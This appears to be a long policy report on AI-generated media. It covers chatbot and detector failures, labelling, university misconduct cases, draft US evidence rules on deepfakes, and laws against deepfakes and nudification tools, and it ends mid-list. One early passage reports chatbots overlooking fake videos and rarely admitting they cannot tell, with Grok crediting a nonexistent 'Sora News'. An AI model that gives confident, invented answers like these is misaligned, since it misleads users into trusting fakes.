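People without a detection tool may ask a chatbot whether content is AI-generated. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, tested chatbots on videos from Sora. Without the visible watermark, ChatGPT failed to recognise 92% of the videos as AI-made, although OpenAI makes both ChatGPT and Sora. With the watermark, according to The Decoder, ChatGPT missed 7.5%, Grok missed 30% and Gemini missed none.

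The chatbots rarely said that they couldn't detect AI-generated content. ChatGPT did so in 2.5% of tests, Gemini in 10% and Grok in 13%. Grok attributed one fake video to "Sora News", a news organisation that doesn't exist. Someone who relies on such an answer may trust a fake more than if they had never asked.

### What labels do to viewers

A label may tell people that AI made something without changing what they do about it. The Washington Post reports that Arosha Bandara of the Open University and Dilrukshi Gamage of the University of Colombo found that labels effectively informed people that content was fake. The Dais, a Canadian policy institute, showed Canadians AI-generated content with several kinds of label in an imitation of Facebook. It found that small labels had no meaningful effect on whether people trusted or shared the content.

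Only a label that covered the whole screen until the user dismissed it significantly reduced exposure to the content. No platform uses such a label. The experiment used a survey and a mock feed, where people may pay more attention than they do on their phones. If so, small labels probably have even less effect in ordinary use.

Meta's own figures also suggest that people rarely look beyond the label. Meta's *Labeling AI Content* (2025) reports that over 29 days in October 2024, Instagram displayed its "AI info" label more than a trillion times, and users clicked on it or otherwise responded about 60 million times, or roughly six times in every 100,000 views. Many users may have read the label without clicking, but very few will see important details that are placed behind a click, as California's law would allow.

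Labels could also affect how much people trust the content around them. Ziv (2026) argues in *Why AI Watermarks and Detectors Could Backfire* that these tools create false confidence in whatever is marked as genuine. Germani and Spitale expect a similar effect for unmarked content. Both are arguments rather than measurements, but one can calculate how much confidence a missing label deserves. Suppose 100 of 1,000 pictures are AI-made and the platform never labels a real one as AI.

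| Share of AI pictures labelled | AI pictures without a label | Share of unlabelled pictures that are AI-made |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 10% |
| 14% (Instagram, March 2026) | 86 | 8.7% |
| 67% (LinkedIn and Pinterest, March 2026) | 33 | 3.5% |
| 95% | 5 | 0.6% |

Better labelling leaves fewer unlabelled fakes but could make each one more persuasive, because viewers have more reason to trust pictures without labels. At Instagram's rate, viewers can infer almost nothing from a missing label, though labelling some pictures encourages them to assume that the rest are real. At 95%, trusting an unlabelled picture is usually right, but viewers will also trust the five in every 100 fakes that remain unlabelled. Those will probably include the worst ones, since people who intend to deceive have the most reason to remove the marks.

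Labels can also reduce trust in accurate content. A label describes how a picture or text was made, but viewers may take it as a warning that the content is false. An accurate article drafted by AI would then lose credibility it deserves, as would a real photograph that a detector wrongly flagged. A full-screen label makes this worse because it hides accurate AI content along with fakes.

A platform therefore has good reason to match the strength of its notice to the strength of the evidence. It could justify covering the screen with a notice when a reliable mark identifies a deceptive deep fake. When only a detector has flagged the video, a small notice does less harm if the video is genuine, though judging by the Canadian evidence it will also do little to stop a fake.

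## Detector results in courts and universities

A wrong label on a real video can reduce its creator's audience until somebody removes the label, but a university or court that misjudges whether something is AI-generated can do lasting harm. A student may fail a course and have to explain a misconduct finding to employers. A litigant may lose a case because the judge excluded a genuine recording or the jury believed a fake one. These institutions therefore require a certain standard of proof before they act against someone.

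### What a flag adds to the proof

US civil courts usually require a claim to be more likely true than not, meaning a probability above 50%. Criminal courts require proof beyond reasonable doubt, a much stricter standard with no official percentage. Universities choose their own standard.

The earlier formula for platforms helps explain why the standards differ. If *W* is the loss from wrongly finding against a student and *M* is the loss from missing a case, the probability that she used AI must exceed *W* / (*W* + *M*). That threshold is 50% if the two errors are equally bad, and about 91% if a wrong finding is ten times as bad as a missed case.

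Whether a flag meets the threshold depends on the detector and on how likely AI use was beforehand. The table gives the lowest starting probability of AI use at which a flag alone would meet the threshold.

| Probability the panel requires | Detector that catches 90% and wrongly flags 1% | Detector that catches 97% and wrongly flags 0.02% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.1% | 0.02% |
| 91% | 10% | 0.2% |
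| 99% | 52% | 2% |

The first detector meets the 91% standard only if at least one in ten essays is AI-generated, while the second meets it even if only one in 500 is.

The second detector performs like the best commercial tools when tested on writing from before ChatGPT, but its average error rate may not apply to the student in front of the panel. Suppose her writing is so similar to a chatbot's that the detector would flag 20% of her honest essays, and that one in ten essays on the course is AI-generated. If the detector flags her essay, the probability that she used AI is only about 35%, which is too low for even the lowest standard of proof. The panel usually can't tell whether her writing is this prone to false flags without looking at her other work.

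### University findings that failed on review

In autumn 2024, Orion Newby, a first-year student at Adelphi University in New York State, handed in a history paper on Christianity and Islam. His professor ran it through the AI detector made by Turnitin, a company that sells plagiarism-detection software, and got a score of 100%. According to *Autistic Adelphi University Student Accused By Professor of Using AI to Cheat*, the university's violation report didn't explain how Turnitin calculated the score. Newby denied using AI and said his only help came from a tutor in Adelphi's programme for autistic students.

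Adelphi University gave a student a zero for a paper and ordered him to take a course on plagiarism. A second offence could have led to suspension or expulsion, according to Plagiarism Today's *Adelphi Student Wins AI Plagiarism Lawsuit* (2026). The university rejected his appeal, and he sued in July 2025.

On 28 January 2026, Judge Randy Sue Marber ordered Adelphi to clear Newby's record. Newsday quotes her as calling the university's decisions "without valid basis and devoid of reason". She also found that Adelphi had broken its own rules, as the law firm LCW explains in *Court Rules That University Must Expunge Record for Student*. Those rules promised students an adviser and a meaningful chance to be heard, and Newby got neither. The administrator who made the original finding also decided the appeal.

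Newby brought the case under Article 78, a New York procedure for challenging arbitrary decisions. Steptoe's *AI and Plagiarism in Higher Education*, another law firm's analysis, stresses that Adelphi had failed to consider his evidence. The judgment therefore concerns how the university reached its decision and doesn't settle how accurate Turnitin's detector is. A university that gave a student a proper hearing could still use a flag as part of its case, but it would need to read the score correctly. Turnitin's 100% score meant that the detector had classified the whole paper as AI-generated, not that Newby was certain to have cheated.

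Students in England and Wales can complain about their universities to the Office of the Independent Adjudicator (OIA). Times Higher Education's *Students win plagiarism appeals over generative AI detection tool* describes two complaints that the OIA upheld. In one, AI detection software had already wrongly flagged an earlier essay by the same student. The OIA found that the university hadn't properly considered the student's evidence, including planning and preparation for the essay. The university reconsidered the case and found no misconduct.

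The other complaint came from an international student who received a zero after Turnitin reported "substantial amounts" of AI-generated content. The student admitted using Grammarly, an AI-powered writing assistant, but had thought this was allowed because English was not their first language. Turnitin may well have been right that AI had altered the text, but the dispute was about what the university permitted, which a detector cannot determine.

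These cases show that a university can uphold a detector result on internal appeal if nobody weighs it against the student's own evidence. They can't be used to estimate how often universities punish honest students, because students who accept a penalty or lose an appeal seldom make the news.

### Keeping the detector as one signal

A university could keep its detector and use flags only to decide whom to question. This takes little staff time, since software can check every essay while staff talk to only a few students. It also gives teachers a better guide than their own impressions.

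As in the earlier base-rate example, if 1% of essays are AI-made, a student flagged by the first detector has about a 48% chance of having used AI. The teacher then asks her to explain the essay. In this invented example, 60% of students who had AI write their essays can't explain them, and 10% of honest students can't either, because of nerves or poor memory. The probability that the flagged student used AI rises to about 85% if she can't explain her essay and falls to about 29% if she can.

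Even with the bad interview, the case falls short of the 91% standard, so the teacher would need more evidence, such as the document's editing history or an earlier essay written under supervision. Such evidence is most useful when it doesn't share the detector's weaknesses. A detector may wrongly flag a student because she writes simple English as a second language, and she may then do badly in a spoken interview for much the same reason. Counting these as two independent signs of cheating would exaggerate the case against her. A teacher who knows the detector's score before the interview may also judge hesitant answers more harshly.

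The other weakness is that the university questions only students the detector flags. Someone who runs an AI-written essay through a good humanizer is never asked to explain it. Questioning a random sample of unflagged students would partly fix this and let the university estimate how much its detector misses.

### Supervised, oral and staged assessment

Australia's higher education regulator, TEQSA, no longer treats detection as the basis for trusting assessments. TEQSA (2023) wrote that detecting AI use reliably appeared "almost impossible". Its later guidance, *Enacting assessment reform in a time of artificial intelligence* (2026), calls detection with certainty "all but impossible" and asks universities to change their assessments instead.

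The best text detectors almost never flag human writing in tests, which makes TEQSA's assessment sound too pessimistic. But TEQSA's problem differs from a disciplinary panel's, because Australian universities must demonstrate that their students have achieved the learning outcomes a course promises. A panel can drop a doubtful case and harm nobody, but a university that can't detect disguised AI text can't vouch for the students who submit it. For this purpose, missed cases matter at least as much as false accusations, and the detection rates for disguised text are much less reassuring than the false-positive rates.

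One approach TEQSA recommends treats the whole degree as a connected system, with several secure assessments spread across it. Future Campus' *From Compass to Map* (2025) contrasts this redesign with a "technological arms race of detection". A student might write most of her essays at home with AI's help, but at certain points she would have to demonstrate her abilities under conditions the university controls.

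TEQSA can pressure universities to comply. It expected to shift from an "educative-led" to a "regulatory-led" approach by about the beginning of 2026, according to an announcement quoted in the education newsletter needednowlt. Universities would have to show how they manage the risk when they apply for registration or course accreditation.

Times Higher Education's *Universities’ AI safeguards promote ‘enforcement illusion’* describes a paper that argues similarly against rules universities can't enforce. Its examples of better design include writing essays under supervision, answering unpredictable questions in an oral exam, and having a tutor sign off laboratory work, all of which involve someone watching the student do at least part of the work. The paper doesn't prescribe one format, because universities assess too many kinds of skill.

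The main expense of oral exams is staff time. If a 15-minute exam needs one examiner, 1,000 students take 250 hours, or almost seven working weeks for one person, not counting preparation or appeals. A second examiner doubles that. Holding exams at a few points in a degree, rather than in every subject, saves much of this time. In a degree with 24 subjects, an oral exam in every subject would take six hours per student, while exams at six points would take 90 minutes. These figures are illustrative, and a real comparison would subtract the time staff now spend on marking and misconduct hearings.

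Secure assessment also has drawbacks besides its expense. needednowlt lists threats to equity and limited validity among the objections. A timed essay in an exam hall can't test whether a student can research a question for a month, and oral exams can disadvantage students with anxiety or a speech impairment. Staged assessment, in which the student discusses an outline and a draft before handing in the final essay, keeps the longer task. But it takes more of the tutor's time than an exam, and it gives weaker assurance that the work is the student's own, because the student could still use AI between meetings.

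Replacing the detector makes most sense where the university has to certify a particular skill, such as a nurse's ability to calculate a dose. For a weekly essay that counts for 5% of a grade, a detector flag followed by a conversation with the student may be good enough. If the university allows AI on that essay, it doesn't need a detector or a replacement for one.

### How US courts authenticate evidence

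Courts have to work with whatever recordings of the disputed events exist. In US federal courts, the party offering an item of evidence must first authenticate it. Rule 901(a) of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires only enough evidence to support a finding that the item is what that party says it is. Rule 901(b) gives examples for ten types of evidence, according to *Adapting the Rules of Evidence for the Age of AI* (2025), a note by the law firm Quinn Emanuel. For a video, testimony from someone who was there is usually enough.

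To admit the video, the judge needs to find only that a reasonable jury could believe that witness. The jury then sees the video and decides whether it is genuine. Capra (2024), a law professor and reporter to the committee that drafts changes to these rules, describes how a judge could admit a deepfake under this mild standard and a jury, unable to tell that it is fake, could decide the case wrongly.

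A forthcoming article, whose abstract is reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Wang, Cerrone & Sevier on the Authentication Illusion* (2026), criticises the rules more broadly for assuming that judges and jurors can distinguish genuine from synthetic media, or at least recognise when they can't. People did little better than chance in the experiments on human detection, which gives good reason to doubt this assumption. But the participants usually had only the item itself, while a jury also hears where a recording came from, and lawyers can cross-examine the person who made it.

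### Rule 707 and draft Rule 901(c)

The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) has drafted separate rules for two kinds of evidence. Draft Rule 707 covers evidence that everyone agrees is AI output, such as a program's judgment that two works of art are similar. Draft Rule 901(c) covers evidence that one side calls genuine and the other calls a deepfake.

Rule 707 is meant to close a gap. An expert who testifies must meet reliability requirements under Rule 702, but a party might avoid them by offering a program's output without an expert. Under the revised draft, the proponent would have to show that the output:

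- will help the judge or jury
- is based on sufficient facts or data
- comes from reliable principles and methods
- reflects a reliable application of those methods to the case

The proponent would ordinarily need an expert to explain how the system produced the output. In exceptional circumstances, other proof could suffice, such as convincing validation studies showing a low error rate. The proponent would also have to give the other side reasonable notice.

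The draft doesn't mention AI detectors, but its wording seems to cover them. A printout shown to the jury in which a detector rated a recording 98% likely to be AI-generated would be an AI system's prediction on a question that normally needs an expert. The draft note would have the court ask whether anyone had validated the system in circumstances similar to the case, and whether independent evaluators had tested it. If the recording were a compressed voicemail, a detector tested only on clean studio speech would have trouble meeting the first requirement.

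The committee voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish an earlier version of Rule 707 for comment, with the Department of Justice dissenting, according to Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. The law firm Baker Botts counts more than 70 written comments. Many people objected that the original term, "machine-generated" evidence, was too broad. In May 2026 the committee revised the draft but decided not to republish it yet. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated at the time that no version could take effect for more than three years.

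Rule 901(c) has not reached public comment. The committee doesn't think courts need the rule now, but it wants a finished text in reserve because technology changes quickly and rule-making is slow. In early 2026 the Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the federal courts, surveyed federal judges about deepfakes. Of the 931 who responded, 15 reported that a party had challenged an item of evidence as a deepfake, and most of those 15 had seen it only once, according to *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026).

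The survey counts only fakes that somebody challenged. Brinsa describes a federal case in Texas in which a confidential informant gave the government fabricated audiovisual material. Prosecutors obtained an indictment based on it, then later had the case dismissed without giving a reason on the docket. The fabrication came out in open court when a judge sentenced the informant for obstruction of justice, and the rule-makers learned of it because one judge mentioned it in the survey. Nobody has established that generative AI made the material.

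The committee heard from experts in Boston on 15 October 2026. Brinsa reports that Shira Anderson, policy counsel at OpenAI, doubted that any scientific method for detecting AI images would exist in the future. Her prediction supports the case for a rule that doesn't depend on software. But Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reported in November that officials were "inching toward mothballing" the AI rules project.

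Dropping draft Rule 901(c) might have a limited effect. Esquire Solutions' *Federal Judges Set Bar for Deepfake Evidence Challenges* reports that most of the surveyed judges said they would already handle a deepfake challenge roughly as the draft proposes. But without a written rule, the parties can't be sure in advance what their judge will require.

### A disputed voicemail

Suppose a supplier sues a restaurant chain for $200,000. His main evidence is a voicemail in which the chain's manager seems to agree to a large order. The manager says somebody cloned her voice with AI. Under the current rule, the supplier can testify that he received the message and knows her voice, and the jury will probably hear it. Under draft Rule 901(c), the dispute would go as follows.

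1. The manager tells the supplier before the trial that she will challenge the voicemail, so that he has time to respond.
2. She presents evidence from which a reasonable person could find that generative AI made all or part of the message. Simply calling it a deepfake is not enough. She produces phone records that show no call from her number that day, and points out that the supplier has handed over a re-saved copy without the original file.
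3. If the judge accepts that this is enough, the burden moves to the supplier. He must now persuade the judge that the voicemail is more likely than not authentic. His own recognition of her voice will not ordinarily be enough, because a good clone would have fooled him too. He might get the original from the company that runs his voicemail, or find a record of a call from another of the manager's phones.
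4. The judge decides. If she thinks there is a 45% chance that the voicemail is authentic, she excludes it, although today's rule would probably let the jury hear it. If she puts the chance at 60%, she admits it, and the manager can still argue to the jury that it is fake.

Both of the manager's points in the second step are on a list that Capra has proposed adding to the note on the rule. The list also includes odd metadata, inconsistent timestamps, gaps in the record of who held the file, audio glitches, and the proponent's known use of generative AI tools. Brinsa observes that at most two of the eight items concern what someone can see or hear in the recording. The rest concern the file's history and the circumstances around it.

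Judges are ordinarily not bound by the rules of admissibility when deciding whether to admit an item, so this judge could consider a detector score even if Rule 707 would keep it from the jury. Audio detectors perform badly on unfamiliar recordings, so neither a flag, which would favor the manager, nor the absence of one, which would favor the supplier, would be strong evidence.

The draft leaves open the hard question of whether the manager could satisfy the second step by swearing that she never left the message. Her testimony is evidence, and a reasonable person might believe it, but it doesn't explain how the message came to exist. If a sworn denial were enough, almost anybody could trigger the inquiry, but if it weren't, an honest person with no phone records might be unable to challenge a fake.

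The draft also applies only to generative AI, so the manager must produce evidence that the voicemail was made with it, as well as evidence that the voicemail is fake. If the supplier had hired an impressionist or spliced real recordings in an ordinary audio editor, the voicemail would be just as false, but he would face only the mild standard. The committee is considering whether to widen the rule to all AI, but it still wouldn't cover an impressionist.

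Brinsa worries most that whoever holds a file's history will win the dispute. A large company can retrieve server logs and pay a forensic expert, while a supplier may depend on a voicemail company that deleted the original recording months ago.

### What exposed the Mendones videos

Most of the signs that exposed the fake videos in *Mendones v. Cushman and Wakefield* were visible without special software. The plaintiffs, who had no lawyer, gave a California state court two videos that seemed to show a woman named Geri Haas testifying in their favour. According to Legal Futures' *The next frontier of AI in the courts*, Judge Victoria Kolakowski noticed that the speech was monotone and lacked natural pauses, and that the mouth didn't match the words. The picture also looped. Another exhibit appeared to show the real Haas, so the judge could compare her with the woman in the videos.

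At a hearing in June 2025, plaintiff Maridol Mendones said that some of the witnesses shown in the suspect exhibits were dead or unreachable. The legal education site EDRM reports that this strengthened the judge's suspicion. The judge ordered the plaintiffs to explain why she shouldn't end the case.

The plaintiffs tried to blame Haas for the video. eDiscovery Today's *Deepfake Videos and Images Lead to Terminating Sanctions* (2025) quotes the judge as observing that, if the metadata was accurate, an iPhone 6 Plus had recorded one of the videos. Apple's AI features need a much newer phone and operating system. The metadata undermined the plaintiffs' excuse, though it couldn't prove by itself that the video was fake. On 9 September 2025, Kolakowski imposed a terminating sanction, which threw out the plaintiffs' case.

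These were crude fakes, and a 2026 video generator would probably avoid the looping and the mismatched mouth. But it couldn't have made the missing witnesses available for questioning or made the plaintiffs' account fit the phone. Unlike someone who sees a deepfake on social media, the judge could test those things because the people who submitted the videos had to answer her questions.

### The liar's dividend

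Deepfakes also help people dismiss genuine evidence against them. In 2019, the law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron called this benefit the liar's dividend. As more people learn that convincing fakes exist, someone caught on a real recording can more plausibly claim that it is fake.

In 2023, Tesla's lawyers suggested that a 2016 video of Elon Musk making safety claims about the company's Autopilot system could be a deepfake. According to Purdue Global Law School, the judge called the argument "deeply troubling" because it would let public figures avoid responsibility for anything they had said in public.

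*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) tested whether false claims that a real scandal is misinformation work on voters. The study ran five survey experiments on more than 15,000 American adults, using real scandals involving four politicians. In the text versions, 11,820 people read about a scandal. Two of the experiments also had video versions, with 3,467 people. Participants were then randomly assigned to read the politician's false claim that the story was misinformation, an apology, or no response.

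One kind of false claim stressed that nobody can know what is true any more. The other tried to rally supporters by accusing the politician's opponents of a smear. When the politician was responding to text reports, false claims of misinformation preserved more support than silence or an apology. *Watch out for false claims of deepfakes and actual deepfakes* (2024), the researchers' summary for policymakers, reports that the effect wasn't limited to the politician's own party.

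The claims mostly failed against video, but Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026) consider the video results inconclusive. Stressing uncertainty helped the politician no more than silence did, though there were some signs that blaming opponents worked. The video experiments also did not include an apology for comparison. Grohmann and colleagues point out that the optimistic reading assumes that people readily believe what they see on video. If better deepfakes make people less ready to do so, the protection that video gave in these experiments may weaken too.

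A court should be harder to mislead than survey participants, who read a politician's denial and give an opinion, because a judge can demand evidence for the denial. The note on draft Rule 901(c) cites two federal decisions that show how existing law limits unsupported claims that evidence is fake. In 2019, an appeals court upheld a decision to exclude a demonstration of how easily someone can fake a text message, because the defence hadn't connected it to the messages in the case. In 2021, a New York court overturned a judgment for the defendant because the defence lawyer had told the jury, without any basis, that the plaintiff's videos were "manufactured".

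Canadian judges have received similar advice. Lee (2026), in *What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence*, explains that courts should neither accept a deepfake claim merely because the technology exists nor dismiss it without considering it. In *R. v. Medow*, an Ontario case from 2025, the court agreed that deepfakes were improving but rejected unsupported claims that somebody had manipulated police body camera footage.

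The first step of Rule 901(c) would write this requirement for evidence into the US rules. It would stop a liar from challenging a genuine recording merely by calling it a deepfake. It would be less effective against a liar who can point to missing metadata or a lost original, since genuine recordings often have those defects after people share them. A woman who filmed a police beating, sent the video to a friend and then lost her phone might have only a compressed copy. If the officer's lawyer persuaded the judge that these defects could support a finding of fabrication, her testimony alone would ordinarily no longer be enough to get the video admitted.

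## Rules that do not depend on detecting AI

A judge who applied draft Rule 901(c) to the disputed voicemail would have to ask whether generative AI made it, but fraud law does not depend on the answer. If the supplier faked the message to win $200,000, he committed fraud whether he used a voice clone, an impressionist or an audio editor.

The elements of a law are the facts that someone must prove before it applies. The table shows whether each rule has an element that requires the content to be synthetic, meaning made or altered with AI or other software.

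| Rule | What somebody must establish | Must the content be synthetic? |
|---|---|---|
| Take It Down Act's removal duty (US) | An intimate image shows the person complaining, who didn't consent to its publication | No |
| Fraud | Somebody relied on a lie and lost by it | No |
| Defamation | A false claim harmed somebody's reputation | No |
| Election deepfake laws (some US states) | A candidate didn't say or do what the content shows | Yes, though usually not by AI in particular |
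| Denmark's draft law on imitations | Somebody shared a realistic digital imitation without consent | Yes, but not by AI in particular |
| Cyprus's law on imitations | Somebody shared an AI-made imitation without consent | Yes, by AI |
| Bans on "nudification" tools (EU, Minnesota) | An AI system makes intimate images of real people without their consent | Nobody has to classify an image found online |
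| Calling back before paying | The person named in the instruction confirms it | No |

The last column covers only what the rule requires, and the parties may still argue about whether a recording is real. For example, a woman who sues over a video that shows her taking a bribe may have to show that she took no bribe. She can do that with travel records that place her in another country on the day of the supposed bribe, without explaining how the video was made.

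### Intimate images, real or fabricated

The Take It Down Act, a US law from May 2025, makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of people without their consent. Bushey and Zweifel-Keegan explain in *TAKE IT DOWN Act* that the ban covers both authentic and synthetic images. According to the FTC (2026), the US consumer protection agency, platforms have had to let people request removal since 19 May 2026, and must take down the image and any known identical copies within 48 hours of a valid request. *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026), a summary by the law firm Orrick, says this duty applies broadly to websites, apps and online services that host users' content.

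A woman who finds a nude picture of herself on a forum makes the same request whether it is a photograph she once sent to a boyfriend or somebody used AI to put her face on another body. The platform doesn't have to find out which it is. If the Act covered only AI-made images, the platform would need an image detector. The most accurate one in the tests by Yu and colleagues caught 60% of AI images, so about four in ten victims of fakes would get no help, and neither would anyone whose real photographs had leaked. The person who posted the picture would also have a reason to claim that it was real, which he doesn't have under the actual Act.

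The criminal part of the Act is less neutral because it has separate offences for authentic images and "digital forgeries". A prosecutor has to choose between them, but an image forged with any software counts as a digital forgery.

Platforms that fail to comply face civil penalties of $53,088 per violation. National Law Review reports that the FTC wrote to major platforms on 11 May 2026 to remind them of the duty. JURIST's *US Federal Trade Commission warns 12 ‘nudify’ websites* (2026) describes similar warnings to sites that undress people in photographs.

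The duty to remove copies covers only identical ones, so if somebody crops the picture and posts it again, the woman may have to make another request. The FTC advises platforms to use hashing to stop removed images from reappearing, and some kinds of hash still match after a small edit. Matching hashes is much easier than detecting AI because the platform already has the picture it is looking for.

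### Fraud, defamation and impersonation

In January 2024, New Hampshire voters received recorded phone calls in which an imitation of Joe Biden's voice urged them not to vote in the state's primary. The Federal Communications Commission fined the political consultant behind the calls $6 million because the calls carried a false caller ID. It could have imposed the same fine if a human impressionist had recorded the message.

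Defamation law also applies regardless of how a picture was made. Suppose a picture shows one footballer handing another an envelope of cash, with a caption about match-fixing. The players can sue over the false accusation whether somebody used AI or ordinary editing software. They can also sue if the picture is a real photograph of one player giving the other a birthday card and only the caption is false.

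These laws don't cover every deception. A fake picture of a flooded city may alarm thousands of people without taking anyone's money or damaging anyone's reputation. A fake that helps a candidate doesn't defame anyone either. Some US states have therefore tried to regulate deceptive election content directly.

### Election deepfake laws in court

California's AB 2839 let anyone who received "materially deceptive" election content sue over it. The law covered audio and visual media that someone had intentionally created or modified digitally, if a reasonable person would mistake the result for an authentic record. A plaintiff had to show manipulation but not the use of AI.

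In *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025), Judge John Mendez of the US District Court for the Eastern District of California struck down the California law. One of the plaintiffs, Christopher Kohls, had made a parody advertisement with an AI imitation of Kamala Harris's voice. The law restricted fakes that could harm a candidate but not fakes that could help one, so it treated speech differently according to its subject and viewpoint. California therefore had to show that the law pursued a compelling interest by the least restrictive means.

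Mendez accepted that protecting elections is a compelling interest, but he found several less restrictive ways to pursue it. Privacy, copyright and defamation law already help people harmed by a fake. California could also have limited AB 2839 to false statements about when, where and how to vote, or let only harmed candidates sue. The law exempted satire only if it carried a label. Mendez wrote that this label, which would have filled the whole screen in many videos, "would kill the joke".

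Courts have treated similar laws in different ways:

- California's AB 2655 required platforms to remove deepfakes of candidates that users reported. Mendez struck it down too, as Bloomberg Government's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* (2025) reports. According to the Washington Examiner's *Court sides with Musk, X on California law restricting election-related AI deepfakes*, he relied on Section 230, a federal law that protects platforms from liability for what users post.
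- Hawaii made it a crime to recklessly distribute media showing candidates doing or saying things they hadn't, if this risked harming them or changing votes. Calvert (2026), in *Regulating Political Deepfakes*, describes how Judge Shanlyn Park permanently blocked the law as a restriction on political speech.
- Minnesota's law is still in force. It applies within 90 days of an election to people who share a deepfake knowingly and intend to harm a candidate or influence the result, according to MediaPost's *Judge Narrows Musk's Challenge To Minnesota Deep Fake Law*.

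Minnesota's law has survived for procedural reasons. Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026) reports that a federal appeals court refused to suspend it because the state legislator who challenged it had waited 16 months to ask. Law360's *X Corp. v. Ellison* (2025) reports that the judge in a separate case brought by X found that the company hadn't shown the kind of harm needed to block the law. Neither decision settles whether the law violates free speech.

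Judges struck down AB 2839 and Hawaii's law because they restricted too much political speech, and AB 2655 because it conflicted with Section 230. None of the three laws failed because AI is hard to detect. A candidate can often prove that a video is false without detecting AI, by showing where she was at the time.

The alternatives that Mendez preferred also have weaknesses. A candidate smeared by a fake two days before the vote can't win a defamation case in time. Mendez's partial answer was fact-checking. He cited expert evidence that the chatbot Grok and X's Community Notes, which users write to correct posts, were already working at scale. But in NewsGuard's test, Grok failed to recognise 30% of fake videos that still carried a visible watermark. His suggestion of a law against lying about voting procedures is more convincing, because an election official can check the polling date in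 a message against the calendar in a minute.

### Rights over a face or voice

Denmark's government has proposed giving everyone a right over realistic digital imitations of their personal characteristics, such as their face and voice. Publishing an imitation would require the person's consent, and the protection would last for 50 years after their death, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026). People could report imitations to platforms as illegal content under the Digital Services Act. The draft exempts satire and social criticism, unless the imitation is misinformation that could seriously endanger other people's rights or interests. On 1 June 2026, the European Commission's *Denmark's proposed copyright rules* (2026) still described the draft as a proposal, with a planned start date of 1 July.

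Cyprus adopted a similar right in March 2026. Wolters Kluwer's *Identity in the Age of Synthetic Doubles* notes that Cyprus borrowed the AI Act's definition of a deep fake, which covers only AI-made or AI-altered content. In the United States, the NO FAKES Act, which members of Congress reintroduced in April 2025, would create a federal right over highly realistic computer-generated replicas of a person's voice or likeness.

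These definitions lead to different results. Suppose a betting company pastes a footballer's face into an advertisement by hand, using ordinary editing software. The Danish draft would probably cover the advertisement because the imitation is digital, but the Cypriot right would not, because the company didn't use AI. If the company had used AI but denied it, the footballer would need evidence of AI use to rely on the Cypriot right.

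The person depicted is usually well placed to recognise an imitation, because she knows what she said and did, but she may also have a reason to lie. If a right covers only fabrications, a politician filmed taking a bribe could benefit from the liar's dividend by reporting the genuine video as an unauthorised imitation. The platform would then have to decide whether the video was real.

Many US states recognise a right of publicity, an older kind of likeness right that doesn't depend on detecting AI. It stops a company from using someone's face in an advertisement without permission, whether the picture is a photograph or a fake. Legislators can't extend that approach to news and politics, where the public has good reason to see genuine pictures that their subjects would prefer to suppress.

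### Stopping the generator

Removal requests can't keep pace with a popular image generator. *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026) cites an estimate that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images, or roughly 190 a minute, in 11 days after its maker, xAI, introduced a new editing feature. About 23,000 of the images appeared to depict children.

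Since 2 December 2026, the EU has banned some AI systems that generate or manipulate realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of the person engaged in sexually explicit activity, without that person's explicit consent. The ban is in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the AI Act. A parallel ban covers child sexual abuse material. Neither ban was in the European Commission's original proposal, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas.

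A provider breaks the rule in either of two situations:

- It intends the system to make such material.
- The system's design makes such material a foreseeable and reproducible result, without significant technical changes, and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards to prevent it and to correct reported misuse.

An authority can investigate an AI system without finding any AI-made pictures online. It could photograph consenting adult volunteers, ask the system to undress them in the photos, try known ways around its filters and count how often it complies. Possible safeguards include removing sexual images from the training data, training the model to refuse such requests and checking its output. None of these safeguards requires telling real pictures from generated ones, because everything the system produces is synthetic.

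The ban deliberately excludes cartoons and realistic pictures that leave the intimate parts covered, such as a fake picture of a colleague in a bikini. An app that lets customers see themselves in new clothes is also lawful if it doesn't expose intimate parts or has the person's explicit consent. Brightening an existing intimate photograph doesn't count as manipulation, but increasing the nudity does.

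A business or public body that uses an AI system breaks the rule only if it uses the system in order to make the prohibited material. Someone who makes a fake nude picture of a classmate at home is probably not a deployer under the AI Act, which excludes personal, non-professional use. National criminal law would then apply to the person who made the picture, while the AI Act deals with the company that supplied the tool.

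Open-weight models are harder to control. The ban may not cover a provider whose model makes such images only after people substantially retrain it. A ban can still reduce abuse considerably if many abusers depend on easy tools in popular apps.

The maximum fine for breaking the EU ban on AI nudification tools is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026), more than twice the maximum for failing to mark AI output. Enforcement may be uneven at first. The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026) reports that 81 members of the European Parliament raised concerns that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still lacked a proper enforcement framework.

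Minnesota's own ban took effect on 1 August 2026, after only one of 198 legislators voted against it. State officials can fine technology companies whose products let people make AI-generated nude images of real people, according to MPR News' *Judge lets Minnesota enforce anti-nudification app law over xAI objection* (2026). xAI sued five days before the law took effect. On 4 September, a federal judge refused to suspend the law during the lawsuit, partly because xAI had waited almost three months to sue. He also found that the public interest "tips steeply in favor of the State", and noted that xAI didn't dispute the state's interest in curbing such images. The ruling is preliminary, so a court could still strike down the law.

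### Checking the person instead of the video

In January 2024, an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering company, received a message that seemed to come from the chief financial officer and asked for a secret transaction. The employee suspected a scam, but a video call with what looked like the finance chief and several colleagues removed those doubts. Everyone else on the call was a deepfake. The employee made 15 transfers totaling HK$200 million, about $25 million, to five bank accounts, and discovered the fraud only after contacting head office.

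A call-back rule would have put that contact before the payment:

1. The employee ends the video call without paying.
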